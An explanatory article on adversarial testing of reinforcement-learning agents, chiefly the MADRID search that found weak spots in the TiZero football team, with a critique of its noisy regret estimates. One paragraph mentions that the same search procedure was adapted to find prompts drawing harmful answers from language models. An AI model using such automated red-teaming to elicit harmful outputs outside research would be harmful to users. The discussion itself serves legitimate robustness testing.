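# Testing learned policies with adversarial scenarios from football bots and other game-playing agents

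## What is an adversarial scenario, and why use football to find them?

An adversarial scenario is a situation that a tester picks out because a trained AI system does badly in it. Such scenarios matter most for systems trained by reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error. Many systems that learn to play video games or park simulated cars this way do well on average but still fail now and then in situations that a person watching would call easy. Nobody can check every situation by hand, so researchers write programs that search for those where a system fails, and simulated football has proved a convenient place to test these programs.

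### How an agent learns to play

At each step in reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation from its environment and picks an action. The environment then returns a number, called the reward, and the next observation. For a player in a football video game, the observation gives the positions of the ball and the other players, the action might be a pass or a sprint to the left, and the reward comes when somebody scores.

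An agent's policy is the learned rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. In the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. Training adjusts the network to increase the expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. If γ is 0.999, a goal scored 1,000 steps from now counts about 0.37 times as much as a goal scored now.

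A football team also needs an opponent. In self-play, a policy plays against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does and no human expert has to supply examples. However, the policy then sees mainly the kind of football that its earlier versions play.

### Google Research Football

*Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) describes the open-source game used in most of this work. The game simulates eleven-a-side football in three dimensions, with offside, corners, penalties, yellow and red cards, and players who get tired. A match lasts 3,000 steps, or five minutes at ten steps a second. At each step a player chooses from 19 actions: running in one of eight directions, three kinds of pass, a shot, a sliding tackle, dribbling, sprinting, three commands for stopping what it is doing, and doing nothing.

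The basic reward is +1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one. Researchers call this reward sparse, and it makes learning hard because a team that starts by choosing actions at random has to get past a whole defence and a goalkeeper before it receives any positive reward. Chance also makes learning harder, since the same shot from the same spot may go in one time and miss the next, although researchers can switch this randomness off.

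For a long time, most work on the game avoided the full version. Some researchers used short drills, such as three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper. A 2020 competition on the website Kaggle drew more than 1,000 teams, but each entry controlled only one player at a time, the ball carrier in attack and the nearest defender in defence. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning (2024)* describes this as a simplification of the game. A system named WeKick won. Its successor, TiKick, learned to control a whole team from recordings of WeKick's play.

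### TiZero

*TiZero* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) trained a team to play the full game without any recordings to copy. It controls all ten outfield players, while a simple hand-written rule controls the goalkeeper. The ten players share one neural network, which also receives the player's number so that a defender and a striker can behave differently. Each player chooses its own actions from 268 numbers. The game supplies 115 by default, and TiZero adds others, such as the relative positions of players and a flag for teammates who may be offside. A memory component carries over information from earlier steps.

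Lin and colleagues began training with a hand-designed curriculum of ten difficulty levels. On the lowest level, the players and the ball start close to the opponent's goal, and the opponents are slow and tire quickly, so the team scores often enough to learn from the reward. When the team's results on one level pass a threshold, the next level starts play further back against stronger opponents, which use a copy of the policy from the previous level. Lin and colleagues also added small rewards and penalties: 0.05 for a successful pass before a goal, 0.0001 for each step in possession, and −0.001 for crowding together or leaving the pitch. Holding the ball for an entire match would earn 0.3, much less than the reward for one goal.

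After the curriculum, the policy trained through self-play at full difficulty, in two alternating phases. In the first, it played its most recent saved version in 80% of games and older versions in the rest, until it was winning 80% of the time. In the second, it played the whole pool of saved versions, and the chance of drawing a given opponent was proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the probability of beating that opponent. An opponent that the policy beat half the time was thus drawn 25 times as often as one it beat nine times in ten. Once the average win rate against the pool passed 80%, the policy was added to the pool and the cycle started again. The whole process took 45 days on 800 processors and two A100 graphics chips.

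In matches among the leading systems, TiZero won 85.0%, drew 8.5% and lost 6.5%, while TiKick won 54.3% and WeKick 26.8%. On TrueSkill, a rating based on match results, TiZero scored 45.2, TiKick 37.2 and WeKick 30.9. TiZero also led the public JiDi leaderboard in October 2022, winning 95.8% of its matches. It passed nearly three times as often as TiKick, and Lin and colleagues show it using an offside trap, in which the defenders move up in a line to leave a forward offside.

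The full game is hard without such measures. *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested seven standard learning algorithms on it. Five reached win rates of between 45% and 60% against the game's built-in opponent, and the other two made no progress.

### What a win rate leaves out

A win rate is an average over matches, so it mostly reflects the situations that come up often. A position that comes up in only one match out of a thousand can lower it by at most a tenth of a percentage point, even if the team loses every time.

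Football results can also hide mistakes, because a team that scores enough can give away a silly goal and still win. TiZero, for example, scored 3.42 goals a game on average, with an average goal difference of 2.27, so it conceded a little over one goal a game.

The positions in a match also depend on how the two teams play, and a strong team spends much of the match in positions that suit it. TiZero's curriculum added some variety by starting play from many places, and Lin and colleagues had all the players act at random for a while at the start of episodes so that they would not all begin alike. But neither measure comes near to covering the pitch. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) argues that teams like this overfit their coordination to the settings they trained in and their strategy to the opponents they trained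 against. Ordinary matches repeat those settings and opponents, so they are unlikely to expose either problem.

Random sampling can miss a policy's weak spots. When Samvelyan and colleagues placed the players and the ball at random on the pitch, TiZero still did better than every policy they compared it with. Any weak spots took up too little of the space for random sampling to hit them often. Outside games, *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when it re-ran a simulated car-parking agent on more than 4,500 layouts and the agent failed on 1.4% of them. That failure rate is low, but it doesn't help a driver recognise which layouts to worry about.

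So testers look for failures on purpose. They run a finished policy, the target policy, in many scenarios, each a specific setting of everything the tester may vary. A scenario is valid only if it could arise in use and success in it is possible. A heavy defeat therefore doesn't prove a fault by itself, since no team can save a ball that starts a yard from an empty net. A natural way to check that success is possible is to put another policy, the reference policy, in the same scenario and see whether it succeeds. MADRID, the search program that Samvelyan and colleagues used to test TiZero, makes this comparison for every football position it tries.

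### The start, the opponent and the environment

The starting situation is the easiest thing to change in football. The tester places the players and the ball and lets play run from there. If the goalkeepers stay near their own goals, the tester has twenty players and a ball to place, which takes 42 coordinates. With only ten possible values for each coordinate, there would be 10⁴² starting positions. That is far too many to go through, so testers use searches that build on what they have already found. *FairTest (2026)* lists several tools of this kind from other areas of reinforcement learning. These tools alter a starting state and look for runs that earn little reward.

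A tester can also keep the start the same and change the opponent. Song and colleagues found that policies trained only against the built-in bot learned to exploit its particular weaknesses. They call the resulting strategy "far from being robust", although it beats the strongest version of the bot. They then trained a series of five-a-side policies, each against a mixture of the earlier ones. The first beat the bot, but the second beat the first and lost to the bot. The newest policy beat everything before it only after the eleventh had been trained. When results are cyclical like this, a good record against one opponent is weak evidence of how a policy will do against the next. The extreme case is an adversarial policy, an opponent trained only to beat one fixed target policy.

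That leaves the environment itself, meaning the physics, the bodies and the sensors. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), a testing tool, gives the example of an agent that lands a spacecraft. The agent may land safely under ideal conditions but crash when gravity or the slope of the ground changes slightly. If a faulty sensor overstates its altitude, the agent may fire its engines too late. In football, the equivalents would be faster opponents, players who tire sooner, or false readings of the ball's position.

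The borders between the three are partly a matter of convention. To the team under test, the opponents are part of the world that responds to its actions, and they are often modelled that way mathematically. The distinction is still useful in practice, and the software allows it. *Programmatic Modeling and Generation of Real-Time Strategic Soccer Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (Azad, Kim and colleagues, 2022) connected the football game to a language for writing scenarios, in which one part of the program sets where everyone starts and another sets how the other players behave. For example, a midfielder might hold position until the ball arrives and then shoot, or dribble in zigzags once an opponent gets close.

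What a failure means depends on which of the three the tester changed. If a team fails when gravity is doubled, its developers may reasonably dismiss the result because gravity will not double in a match. A failure from an ordinary arrangement of players under the normal rules is harder to dismiss, since it could happen in the next match.

### Why testers like games

Searching for adversarial scenarios takes many trials, and a game can run them quickly. Kurach and colleagues measured about 140 million steps a day on a single six-core machine, or roughly one full match every two seconds, not counting the time needed to run the policies. Xu and colleagues report that a single test in the simulators used for robots and vehicles can take up to tens of seconds. Tests on a real car or robot would be slower still and might break it. A tester can also restart the game from the same position as often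 as needed, which helps show whether a bad result was due to chance.

Football also has a score, which can largely serve as the oracle, the software testers' term for a means of deciding whether a test passed. Gross and colleagues point out that many systems have no good oracle, so testers have to rely on indirect checks, such as whether a spacecraft uses more thrust when gravity increases. The score does not show which pass was the wrong one, but anybody who knows football can watch the replay and form a view.

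Football also has strong policies to test, which matters because finding flaws in a weak team would prove little. Lin and colleagues released the trained TiZero, and Song and colleagues have published further policies with different styles of play, which can serve as opponents or reference policies. A football game is not a good stand-in for a road or a hospital, but it lets researchers quickly identify search methods that do not work.

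### Two meanings of "transfer"

Papers in this area use the word "transfer" for two things that are easy to run together.

Trying a scenario on other policies helps show whether a weakness is specific to the policy being tested. Suppose a search finds a position that TiZero plays badly. If other teams also play it badly, the position may simply be hard, or the teams may share a weakness, perhaps because they trained in similar ways. If the others play it well, the weakness is specific to TiZero. An early experiment by Kurach and colleagues shows how specific a weakness can be, although the weakness was to an opponent rather than a position. They trained a policy, A, that beat the game's built-in bot by 4.25 goals on average, then froze A and trained a second policy, B, against it. B beat A by 11.93 goals but lost to the bot by 0.27, so what it had learned about beating A did not help it against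 a bot that A beat comfortably.

The other meaning of transfer is applying the search method in a new field. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, a doctoral thesis (Samvelyan, 2024), follows one line of research from game worlds to football positions and then to prompts that draw harmful answers out of language models. The procedure of altering a test case and keeping the most damaging version of each kind carried over to language models, but the football positions it found did not, because a list of player coordinates is meaningless as a chatbot prompt. A method can therefore spread to many fields even if each failure it finds is specific to one policy, so evidence that the method transfers is not evidence that the failures do, or vice versa.

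## How does a search find football positions that a strong team plays badly?

The simplest way to test a football policy on an awkward position is to think of one and set it up. Google Research Football allows this, but its scenario files need exact coordinates for the ball and every player, so each file gives only one position. Scenic4RL, which Azad and colleagues built to connect the game to the scenario language Scenic, makes this easier.

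### Scenarios written by hand

A Scenic program describes many possible positions. In one 22-line example, an attacking midfielder starts somewhere in the arc at the edge of the penalty area, a teammate starts five to ten metres in front of the midfielder, and a defender stands three to five metres to the teammate's left. Each run picks exact positions at random from these ranges. The program therefore defines a probability distribution over starting positions and the other players' behaviour.

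Azad and colleagues wrote 13 small drills in this way, nine for defending and four for attacking, and trained policies on them with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They then tested each policy on a version of its drill with the same formation and behaviour but different starting positions. They did the same for five drills that come with the game. In one of these, where two attackers face a defender and a goalkeeper, the policies reached an average goal difference of about 0.6 in training but failed when the players started on the other side of the pitch. Performance dropped clearly in most of the attacking drills, but not in several of the defending drills. Azad and colleagues suspect that the defenders coped better because they had trained from a wider range of positions. That is plausible, but other differences between attacking and defending could also explain the result.

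Azad and colleagues also tested a full-team policy, released by the developers of the football game, that beat the easy version of the built-in opponent by an average of 6.99 goals a match. They gave it a position with two unmarked teammates near the opponent's goal. At first the built-in bot controlled these teammates and ran them straight towards the ball, which spoiled the test, so the researchers wrote a behaviour that kept the teammates near the goal and onside. The policy then averaged a goal difference of only 0.1 per attempt. An attempt ends with the first goal, when the ball goes out, or when the other team wins it, so the best possible average is 1 and the result isn't directly comparable with 6.99. Still, a good team should do much better than 0.1 with two free players in front of goal. After further training on a mirror image of the position, the policy averaged 0.67 on the original,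 which shows that the position was winnable.

This approach requires somebody to think of the weakness first. Azad and colleagues had to suspect that the policy might overlook free teammates before they could write a test for it. A tester who knows football will suspect many weaknesses, and the positions written to test them will look like real football. But a Scenic program draws positions from the ranges its author chose, without searching for the worst cases within them. MADRID, from Samvelyan and colleagues, instead starts from random positions and works towards ones that the policy plays badly.

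### Scoring a position by regret

To find positions that a strong team plays badly, a search needs a score for comparing how much each position exposes the target policy's weaknesses. Using only the target's own result as the score leads the search to hopeless positions. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem with mazes. A program rewarded only for making an agent fail can maximize its reward by building mazes with no path to the goal.

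Regret avoids this. It measures how much worse the target policy does in a scenario than the best possible policy would. Let V(A, B) be the average result of team A against team B from a given starting position, where a match counts as +1 if A scores, −1 if B scores and 0 if nobody scores in time. Then

regret = V(best, target) − V(target, target)

where "best" is the policy that would do best against the target from that position. The target is the opponent in both terms, so the only difference is who plays the side under test. If the position is hopeless, both terms are −1 and the regret is 0. If anybody could score from it, both terms are +1 and the regret is again 0. Regret is high only where a better team would have got a better result. Dennis and colleagues used it to choose environments for training, but it can score tests of a finished policy just as well.

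Unfortunately, nobody knows the best policy for full-scale football. TiZero cannot stand in for it, since its weaknesses are the very thing in question. A tester could train a new policy to play each position as well as possible against TiZero, but that would be far too slow for a search that tries thousands of positions. MADRID therefore uses reference policies that already exist:

estimated regret = V(reference, target) − V(target, target)

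No reference policy can do better than the best policy, so V(reference, target) is never higher than V(best, target), and the estimate is a lower bound on the true regret. If the reference policy plays this one position better than the target does, the target could have done better too, even if the reference policy is not a strong team in general.

The true regret may be much larger than the estimate. If the target and all the reference policies miss the same easy chance, the estimate is 0 and gives no reason to keep the position, even though a good team would score from it.

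The estimate can also be too high. The lower bound holds for true averages, but a tester has only the results of a few matches, in a game that involves a good deal of chance. In an invented extreme case, every match from a position ends in +1 or −1 with equal probability, whichever policy is playing. The true regret is 0, but if the tester runs four matches with the reference policy and four with the target, the estimate will be 1 or more about 14% of the time.

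The way the tester combines match results also matters. Dennis and colleagues compared the best run of their second agent with the average run of the agent in training, and found that this gave a less noisy signal for building environments that were hard but solvable. With four runs each in the coin-toss position, their formula would give an average regret of about 0.88 where the true regret is 0. MADRID uses averages on both sides of the comparison, which removes this bias but not the noise. Samvelyan describes the same danger in training, where poor estimates of regret can steer a program towards situations in which the agent did badly only by chance.

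### Keeping the worst position of each kind

MADRID uses quality-diversity search, which looks for many good solutions that differ from one another. An ordinary search for the single position with the highest regret would give the tester one fault, and perhaps many near-copies of it. MADRID's basic algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) set out in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*.

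The user of MAP-Elites first chooses a descriptor, meaning the features that should vary from one solution to the next. Mouret and Clune give the example of a search for fast robots, with height and weight as the descriptor. The algorithm divides the possible values into a grid, called the archive, and tries to find the fastest robot for each cell: the fastest tall and heavy one, the fastest tall and light one, and so on. It begins with some random solutions and then repeats four steps:

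1. Select a stored solution at random.
2. Mutate it, by making a copy with small random changes.
3. Evaluate the copy, by measuring its score and its descriptor.
4. Keep the copy if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the solution already there. Otherwise throw it away.

In MADRID, the solutions are football positions, the score is the estimated regret, and the descriptor is where the ball starts. A position with the ball by the corner flag competes only with other positions that have the ball there, so a position with the ball in front of goal cannot replace it, even if its estimated regret is higher.

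Mouret and Clune argue that searching all the cells together helps with each one, because a good solution for one cell often comes from changing a solution in another. In football, shifting the ball a few metres can move a promising arrangement of players into the next cell. To test whether building on earlier finds helps, Samvelyan and colleagues ran a version of MADRID that kept the archive but drew every new position from scratch. It did about as well as MADRID early on and then fell behind.

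A football tester can put the ball wherever they like, unlike the robot designer, who can't choose a robot's energy consumption directly because it is known only after a test. Mouret and Clune say that MAP-Elites is unnecessary when a user can set the descriptor's values directly, because the user can then go through them one by one. But the ball accounts for only two of the 42 coordinates in a football position, and the other 40 still need a search. MADRID can therefore fill the grid easily, but finding high regret in each cell is hard.

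TiZero does not change during the search. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) notes that methods such as MADRID search only one side of the contest, whereas in self-play both sides change. A fixed target is an advantage for testing because every result in the archive concerns the same policy.

### Learning which changes to make

Plain MAP-Elites changes positions by adding random noise with a fixed spread. With 42 coordinates, this can waste many attempts on changes that make no useful difference. MADRID uses a variant called CMA-ME, from *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2019). CMA-ME learns from its earlier attempts which kinds of change tend to help.

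CMA-ME runs several smaller searches, called emitters, that share one archive. Each emitter draws new solutions from a normal distribution with its own mean and covariance matrix. The emitter searches around the mean, and the covariance matrix sets how far each coordinate tends to move and which coordinates tend to move together. For example, if regret rises in some part of the search when the ball and a particular striker both move left, an emitter that has adapted its matrix will often move them together, while fixed noise does so only by chance.

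MADRID uses what Fontaine and colleagues call improvement emitters. After each batch, the emitter ranks the positions that improved the archive. Positions that filled an empty cell come first, in order of regret. Then come those that beat the position already in their cell, in order of how much they raised the cell's regret. A position that raises a cell's regret from −0.5 to 0.5 therefore ranks above one that raises it from 1.0 to 1.25. The emitter then shifts its mean and covariance matrix towards the highest-ranked positions, which moves the search towards areas where regret can still rise a lot.

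If nothing in a batch improves the archive, the emitter restarts from a randomly chosen solution in the archive. *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination* (2021), which used CMA-ME to generate environments for a simulated human and robot, also resets the covariance matrix at this point, so the emitter does not keep sampling in a way that suited a different area.

Fontaine and colleagues used CMA-ME to search for ways of playing the card game Hearthstone, and it scored more than twice as high as plain MAP-Elites on a standard measure of quality and diversity. Samvelyan and colleagues chose CMA-ME for its record elsewhere and did not compare it with plain MAP-Elites in football, so it's unclear how much it helps there.

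### How Samvelyan and colleagues set up the search

Each scenario consists of 42 coordinates that give the positions of the 20 outfield players and the ball. For the initial scenarios, MADRID draws every coordinate at random from almost the whole pitch, a range of 1.8 units along the pitch and 0.8 across it. The emitters start with noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so a typical early change moves each player by about an eighteenth of the range along the pitch and an eighth of the range across it, enough to free a marked player.

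The archive divides the pitch into 160 cells by where the ball starts and has a separate layer of these cells for each of 51 reference policies, which makes 8,160 places to store positions. Forty-eight of the reference policies are versions of TiZero that its developers saved during training, and the other three are the game's built-in bots at easy, medium and hard settings. Each stored position belongs to one reference policy, and MADRID tests every changed copy of that position with the same policy.

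A match from one of these positions lasts 128 steps, or just under 13 seconds, and stops early if either team scores. MADRID repeats each comparison four times and averages the results. A run of 5,000 iterations took about eight and a half days on one graphics chip and ten processors. MADRID can run TiZero's policy without access to the inside of its neural network, so the same procedure would work on a team built in a completely different way.

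Because the matches are so short, the search finds only mistakes that concede a goal or waste a chance to score within seconds. If bad positioning leads to a goal half a minute later, MADRID scores it as 0. The saved versions of TiZero are convenient reference policies because they already exist, but they share a network design and a training history. If all 48 have the same weakness, only the three bots can reveal it.

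MADRID also doesn't check whether two teams would ever reach a scenario's arrangement of players in a match, which a valid scenario requires. Its reference policy can show only that success was possible. Hand-written scenarios are safer in this respect because people normally base them on situations they have seen in real football.

### One iteration in numbers

The following numbers are invented, but the steps are those of MADRID, with simple random noise in place of an emitter.

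MADRID selects a stored position and its reference policy, for example the thirtieth saved version of TiZero. It then adds noise to all 42 coordinates. If the ball moves from (0.30, 0.10) to (0.38, 0.04), the new position falls in a different cell.

The reference policy then plays four short matches against TiZero from the new position. It scores in three of them, and nobody scores in the other:

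V(reference, target) ≈ (1 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.75

Next, TiZero takes over the reference policy's side and plays four matches against itself from the same position. It concedes once and never scores:

V(target, target) ≈ (0 − 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = −0.25

The estimated regret is the difference:

0.75 − (−0.25) = 1.0

The cell for this ball position and this reference policy already holds a position with a regret of 0.5. The new position's regret of 1.0 is higher, so MADRID replaces the old position with the new one, which later iterations can select and change. Regret can range from −2 to 2 on this scale. In the new position, 0.75 of the regret comes from goals that the reference policy scored and 0.25 from a goal that TiZero conceded when playing against itself, but the archive records only the total.

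Anybody who wants to program this from the paper should know that its pseudocode contains a misprint. The last line should store the new scenario, θ′, but as printed it stores the descriptor, b′. An archive built that way would record where the ball was and lose all 20 players, so the next iteration would have no position to change. The corrected line is

`X(b′, π_R) ← θ′`

where X is the archive and π_R is the reference policy. Samvelyan's thesis repeats the misprint in its chapter on MADRID, although its general description of MAP-Elites has the line right, as does the original by Mouret and Clune. The actual software must have stored the full positions, because Samvelyan and colleagues published videos of play from them.

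### Lucky scores

The regret of 1.0 in the example was estimated from only eight matches. If the reference policy had scored two goals instead of three, and TiZero had not conceded its one goal when playing itself, the estimate would have been 0.5 and the search would have kept the old position.

An archive makes this problem worse because it keeps the highest score found in each cell. Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025) explain in *Extract-QD Framework* that a solution with a lucky score tends to stay in its cell until a luckier one replaces it. In the coin-toss position described earlier, the chance of an estimated regret of 1 or more was about 14%. If a search tries 20 such positions in the same cell, the chance that at least one estimate reaches 1 is about 96%, even though the true regret of all 20 is 0.

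*Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a MAP-Elites search for ways to control a simulated hopping robot. The search scored each solution on a single run. The best solution in the archive had an excellent recorded score of 2,648, but when the researchers watched it, the robot hopped forward a few steps and fell over. MADRID's four repeats make such misleading scores less likely but do not rule them out.

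Flageat and colleagues note that noise can also put a solution in the wrong cell, as when a faulty sensor reports that a robot is walking on three legs while it is using four. MADRID avoids this problem because its descriptor is the ball's starting position, which the program sets itself, so the recorded value is exact.

More repeats would make the scores more accurate, but they would also slow a search that already takes more than a week. Flageat and colleagues propose a more selective method, Extract-ME, which uses a quarter of its evaluations to retest stored solutions. It also keeps up to eight candidates in each cell, so that another can replace the top one if its high score turns out to be luck. MADRID's published procedure doesn't retest stored positions, but a tester can do so after the search by replaying every position in the archive many times and reporting the average score from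 the new matches only.

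## What did the search find wrong with TiZero, and how sound is the finding?

MADRID found positions all over the pitch from which weaker teams seemed to do better than TiZero. Videos of play from these positions show mistakes that a football coach would recognise. The positions' scores are harder to trust, because each is the highest of many noisy estimates.

### MADRID and two simpler searches

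Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with two simpler searches, running each method with three random seeds. One simpler search drew random positions and kept no archive. The other kept an archive but filled it only with newly drawn positions.

With purely random positions, the average estimated regret was slightly below zero. When TiZero plays itself from many random positions, neither side has an advantage on average, so its results average about 0. The reference policies are weaker and concede slightly more often than they score, so subtracting TiZero's average from theirs gives a slightly negative regret. The figure is close to zero because a 128-step game usually has no goals. In full matches, TiZero and its opponents together score about 4.6 goals in 3,000 steps, or roughly one every 650 steps.

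The archive of fresh positions did much better than that, and MADRID did better still. By the end of the search, MADRID had found high-regret positions in every part of the pitch, although regret tended to be highest when the ball started near the goal TiZero was defending.

In about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker reference policy did better than TiZero. The reference policies scored against TiZero in about 70% of games from these positions. Most of the other 30% ended without a goal, which Samvelyan attributes to the randomness of the game. TiZero normally concedes a little over one goal in a full match, or about a 5% chance of conceding in any 128 steps. Much of the difference comes from where the ball starts, since most teams would score more often from in front of goal.

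A regret of 1 can mean either that the reference policy scores where TiZero, playing the same side, does not, or that TiZero concedes a goal when it plays itself, while the reference policy keeps the score level. If both happen, the regret is 2. The highest value Samvelyan and colleagues mention is 1.75, from a position where the reference policy scored and TiZero conceded. With four games on each side of the comparison, this means that seven of the eight games went as badly as possible for TiZero and one was goalless.

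### Eleven weaknesses

To explain the scores, Samvelyan and colleagues watched play from the highest-scoring positions across all the reference policies. They describe eleven weaknesses, and the appendix to Samvelyan's thesis illustrates each one.

Several of the weaknesses are in attack. TiZero passes to teammates who are clearly offside, which gives the other team a free kick. From the same position, the reference policy runs at the goal and scores. Lin and colleagues included flags for possibly offside teammates in what each player observes, so TiZero's players had this information. TiZero also shoots from narrow angles, where the reference policies first move towards the centre of the goal. It keeps the ball when a teammate has a better chance, although even the easiest built-in bot makes the pass. Azad and colleagues found a similar fault in a different football policy, which made little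 use of two unmarked teammates near the goal.

TiZero sometimes hesitates so long before shooting that the goalkeeper or a defender takes the ball. This was the most common fault in the positions the search found using the built-in bots as reference policies. In another example, an attacker could reach the ball before the goalkeeper but runs back instead.

TiZero's players sprint all the time, which causes two further weaknesses. They shoot while sprinting and often miss easy chances, whereas the reference policies stop sprinting before they shoot and score more often. Sprinting also makes TiZero's defenders weak against opponents who move slowly with the ball. The defenders try to block such an opponent's path instead of tackling, and small changes of direction are enough to get past them. In one video, a single opponent walks past three defenders and scores. TiZero learned mainly by playing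 earlier versions of itself, so it may have met few opponents who walked with the ball.

TiZero defends in both terms of the regret calculation, so poor defending alone does not produce high regret. The regret is high here because the reference policy exploits the poor defending and TiZero, when it has the ball, does not.

The remaining weaknesses look stranger. TiZero's players sometimes shoot at their own goal for no apparent reason. A player with the ball sprints back and forth in the same area. A defender takes a poor line and leaves the striker room to shoot. In several positions, almost the whole team runs back towards its own goal while the ball is near the opponent's, leaving one attacker alone.

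Samvelyan and colleagues do not count how many positions show each fault. They write that TiZero "frequently" passes to offside players, but give no rate for these positions or for ordinary matches.

### How much of the score is luck?

An invented example shows how much lucky estimates can inflate the scores in a finished archive.

Suppose a game from some position ends in +1, 0 or −1 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, whichever policy is playing, so the true regret is 0. The result of a single game has a variance of 0.5, so the average of four games has a variance of 0.125. The difference between two such averages has a variance of 0.25, or a standard deviation of 0.5. If a search tries 100 positions like this in one cell, the highest estimate averages about 1.2.

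A hundred tries per cell is realistic. Samvelyan and colleagues used four emitters for 5,000 iterations. If each emitter proposed one position per iteration, they tried 20,000 positions per run, an average of 125 for each of the 160 cells. They don't say how many positions each emitter proposed per iteration, so the total may have been higher.

In the invented example, nearly every cell would end up with a positive score, so the reference policy would appear to do better than TiZero almost everywhere. The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence by itself. If the tester counted the same games used to select the positions, the reference policy would also appear to score in about 64% of its games, although the true rate would still be 25%. An archive of 160 cells would have about a 98% chance of containing at least one position with a regret of 1.75 or more.

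The example is noisier than much of the real search, because a goal within 13 seconds is unlikely from most parts of the pitch. If one game in ten had a goal, with each side equally likely to score it, the best of 100 estimates would average about 0.6, which is a smaller error but still a large one for positions whose true regret is 0.

Repeating the whole search doesn't solve this. Samvelyan and colleagues report a standard error over three seeds, which measures how closely the three runs agree. If luck raises all three results by the same amount, the average will be too high but the standard error won't change.

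Replaying the archived positions in fresh games would solve this problem, but neither the paper nor Samvelyan's thesis reports doing so. Playing 40 new games from each of the 160 positions in one archive would take only 6,400 games, while a run that tries 20,000 positions needs 160,000.

The comparison with the simpler archive gives the finding some support. If every score were pure luck and every position equally noisy, altering a high-scoring position would work no better than drawing a new one, and scores in the two archives would rise together. MADRID's archive reached higher scores, so high-scoring positions must have had something in common with their neighbours. They may have shared a real weakness in TiZero, or they may have shared noisier estimates, since a search that keeps the highest estimates will drift towards positions where goals are frequent and the estimates vary most. MADRID's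 highest scores came with the ball close to a goal, which both explanations predict.

### Is checkpoint 48 the target itself?

A good way to measure the luck would be to run MADRID with TiZero as its own reference policy. The true regret would then be 0 in every position, so any nonzero score in the archive would be due to chance.

Samvelyan and colleagues may have done this by accident. The position with a regret of 1.75 comes from the archive for TiZero-048, one of the 48 saved versions (checkpoints) used as reference policies. If the labels follow the order of training, TiZero-048 is the last checkpoint and could be the same policy as the finished TiZero. Samvelyan and colleagues don't say whether it is.

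There is some evidence that it's a different policy. Samvelyan and colleagues write that TiZero was stronger than all the reference policies on random positions, and it could only beat an exact copy of itself by chance. However, the result they show is an average over all 51 reference policies, so one copy among them would hardly change it.

Checkpoint 48 may be nearly as good as the target even if it is a slightly earlier version. Lin and colleagues found that TiZero's rating levelled off at around 45 towards the end of training. But two equally strong teams can make different mistakes. If the checkpoints are the saved opponents from self-play, each had to beat the one before it in 80% of games before training could move on, so neighbouring checkpoints may play quite differently.

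The estimated regret rose with the rank of the checkpoint, and the three bots produced about as much regret as checkpoints from the middle of training. Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that later checkpoints can expose more severe weaknesses. This makes sense, because a better reference policy takes more of the chances that TiZero misses. But the latest checkpoints are also the most likely to share TiZero's mistakes, and a shared mistake adds nothing to the regret, so it is odd that the reference policies closest to TiZero show the largest gaps. Fresh games from the archive for checkpoint 48 would show whether those gaps are real.

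### Evidence from the videos

The videos are better evidence than the scores for some of the weaknesses. A player chooses to shoot at the wrong goal or pass to someone well offside, so bad luck doesn't easily explain those mistakes the way it can explain a shot going wide or a goalkeeper making a save. The same kinds of mistake also turned up in different positions, whereas luck alone should produce unrelated ones.

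The case is weaker for shots from narrow angles. A pair of videos in which the goalkeeper saves TiZero's shot and the reference policy moves inside and scores doesn't show that moving inside is better, because TiZero's shot might go in as often over a few more games from the same position. The case is also weaker for hesitation and poor defensive lines, which are easy to see in a replay once the viewer knows that a goal followed.

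The search picked positions for their bad results, and Samvelyan and colleagues then chose which examples from them to show. Anybody who watches enough lost games will find mistakes in them. TiZero's network gives each action a probability, so if TiZero draws its actions at random from those probabilities, a strange action in a video may be one that it rarely takes. Counting offside passes over many games from the same position, for both TiZero and the reference policy, would show how often TiZero makes this mistake and whether the reference policy makes it less often.

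The claim about sprinting is the easiest to check because it describes what TiZero's players do all the time, so it doesn't depend on how the search chose its positions. Anyone with the released policy can look for the sprinting in ordinary matches, and could then program an opponent that dribbles slowly and measure how often it gets past TiZero's defenders.

### Could these positions come up in a match?

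MADRID's random starting positions don't depend on the players' roles, so a central defender is as likely to start beside the opponent's goal as beside their own. The regret score does not reward more realistic arrangements.

Random placement often puts players in offside positions. A player is in an offside position when they are in the opponent's half and closer to the goal line than both the ball and the second-last opponent, who is usually the last defender in front of the goalkeeper. The ball and the 20 outfield players are equally likely to be the closest to a given goal, and ten of those 21 are players attacking it, so a given team starts with somebody offside in about 48% of random positions. Attackers in a match try to avoid this, so the random starting positions gave TiZero unusually many chances to make an offside pass. However, the reference policies shown in the examples had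 the same chances and didn't take them.

A scenario sets where the players stand but not how fast they are moving or where they have just been. TiZero has a memory of earlier steps, but Samvelyan and colleagues started every scenario at the beginning of a game, when that memory is empty. If the same arrangement came up in the fortieth minute, TiZero would have the preceding steps in memory and might react differently.

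However, TiZero had trained from staged positions with an empty memory in the early levels of Lin and colleagues' curriculum, though not from positions scattered at random.

Whether a position could occur in a match matters more for some weaknesses than for others. The team that ran back towards its own goal may have been responding to an arrangement that no match would produce, but players can dribble slowly or shoot from a narrow angle without any unusual arrangement. Samvelyan and colleagues don't report comparing their positions with recorded matches. A tester could measure how far each archived position lies from the nearest one in a large set of matches, or start the search from recorded positions and allow only small changes.

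### Other football teams

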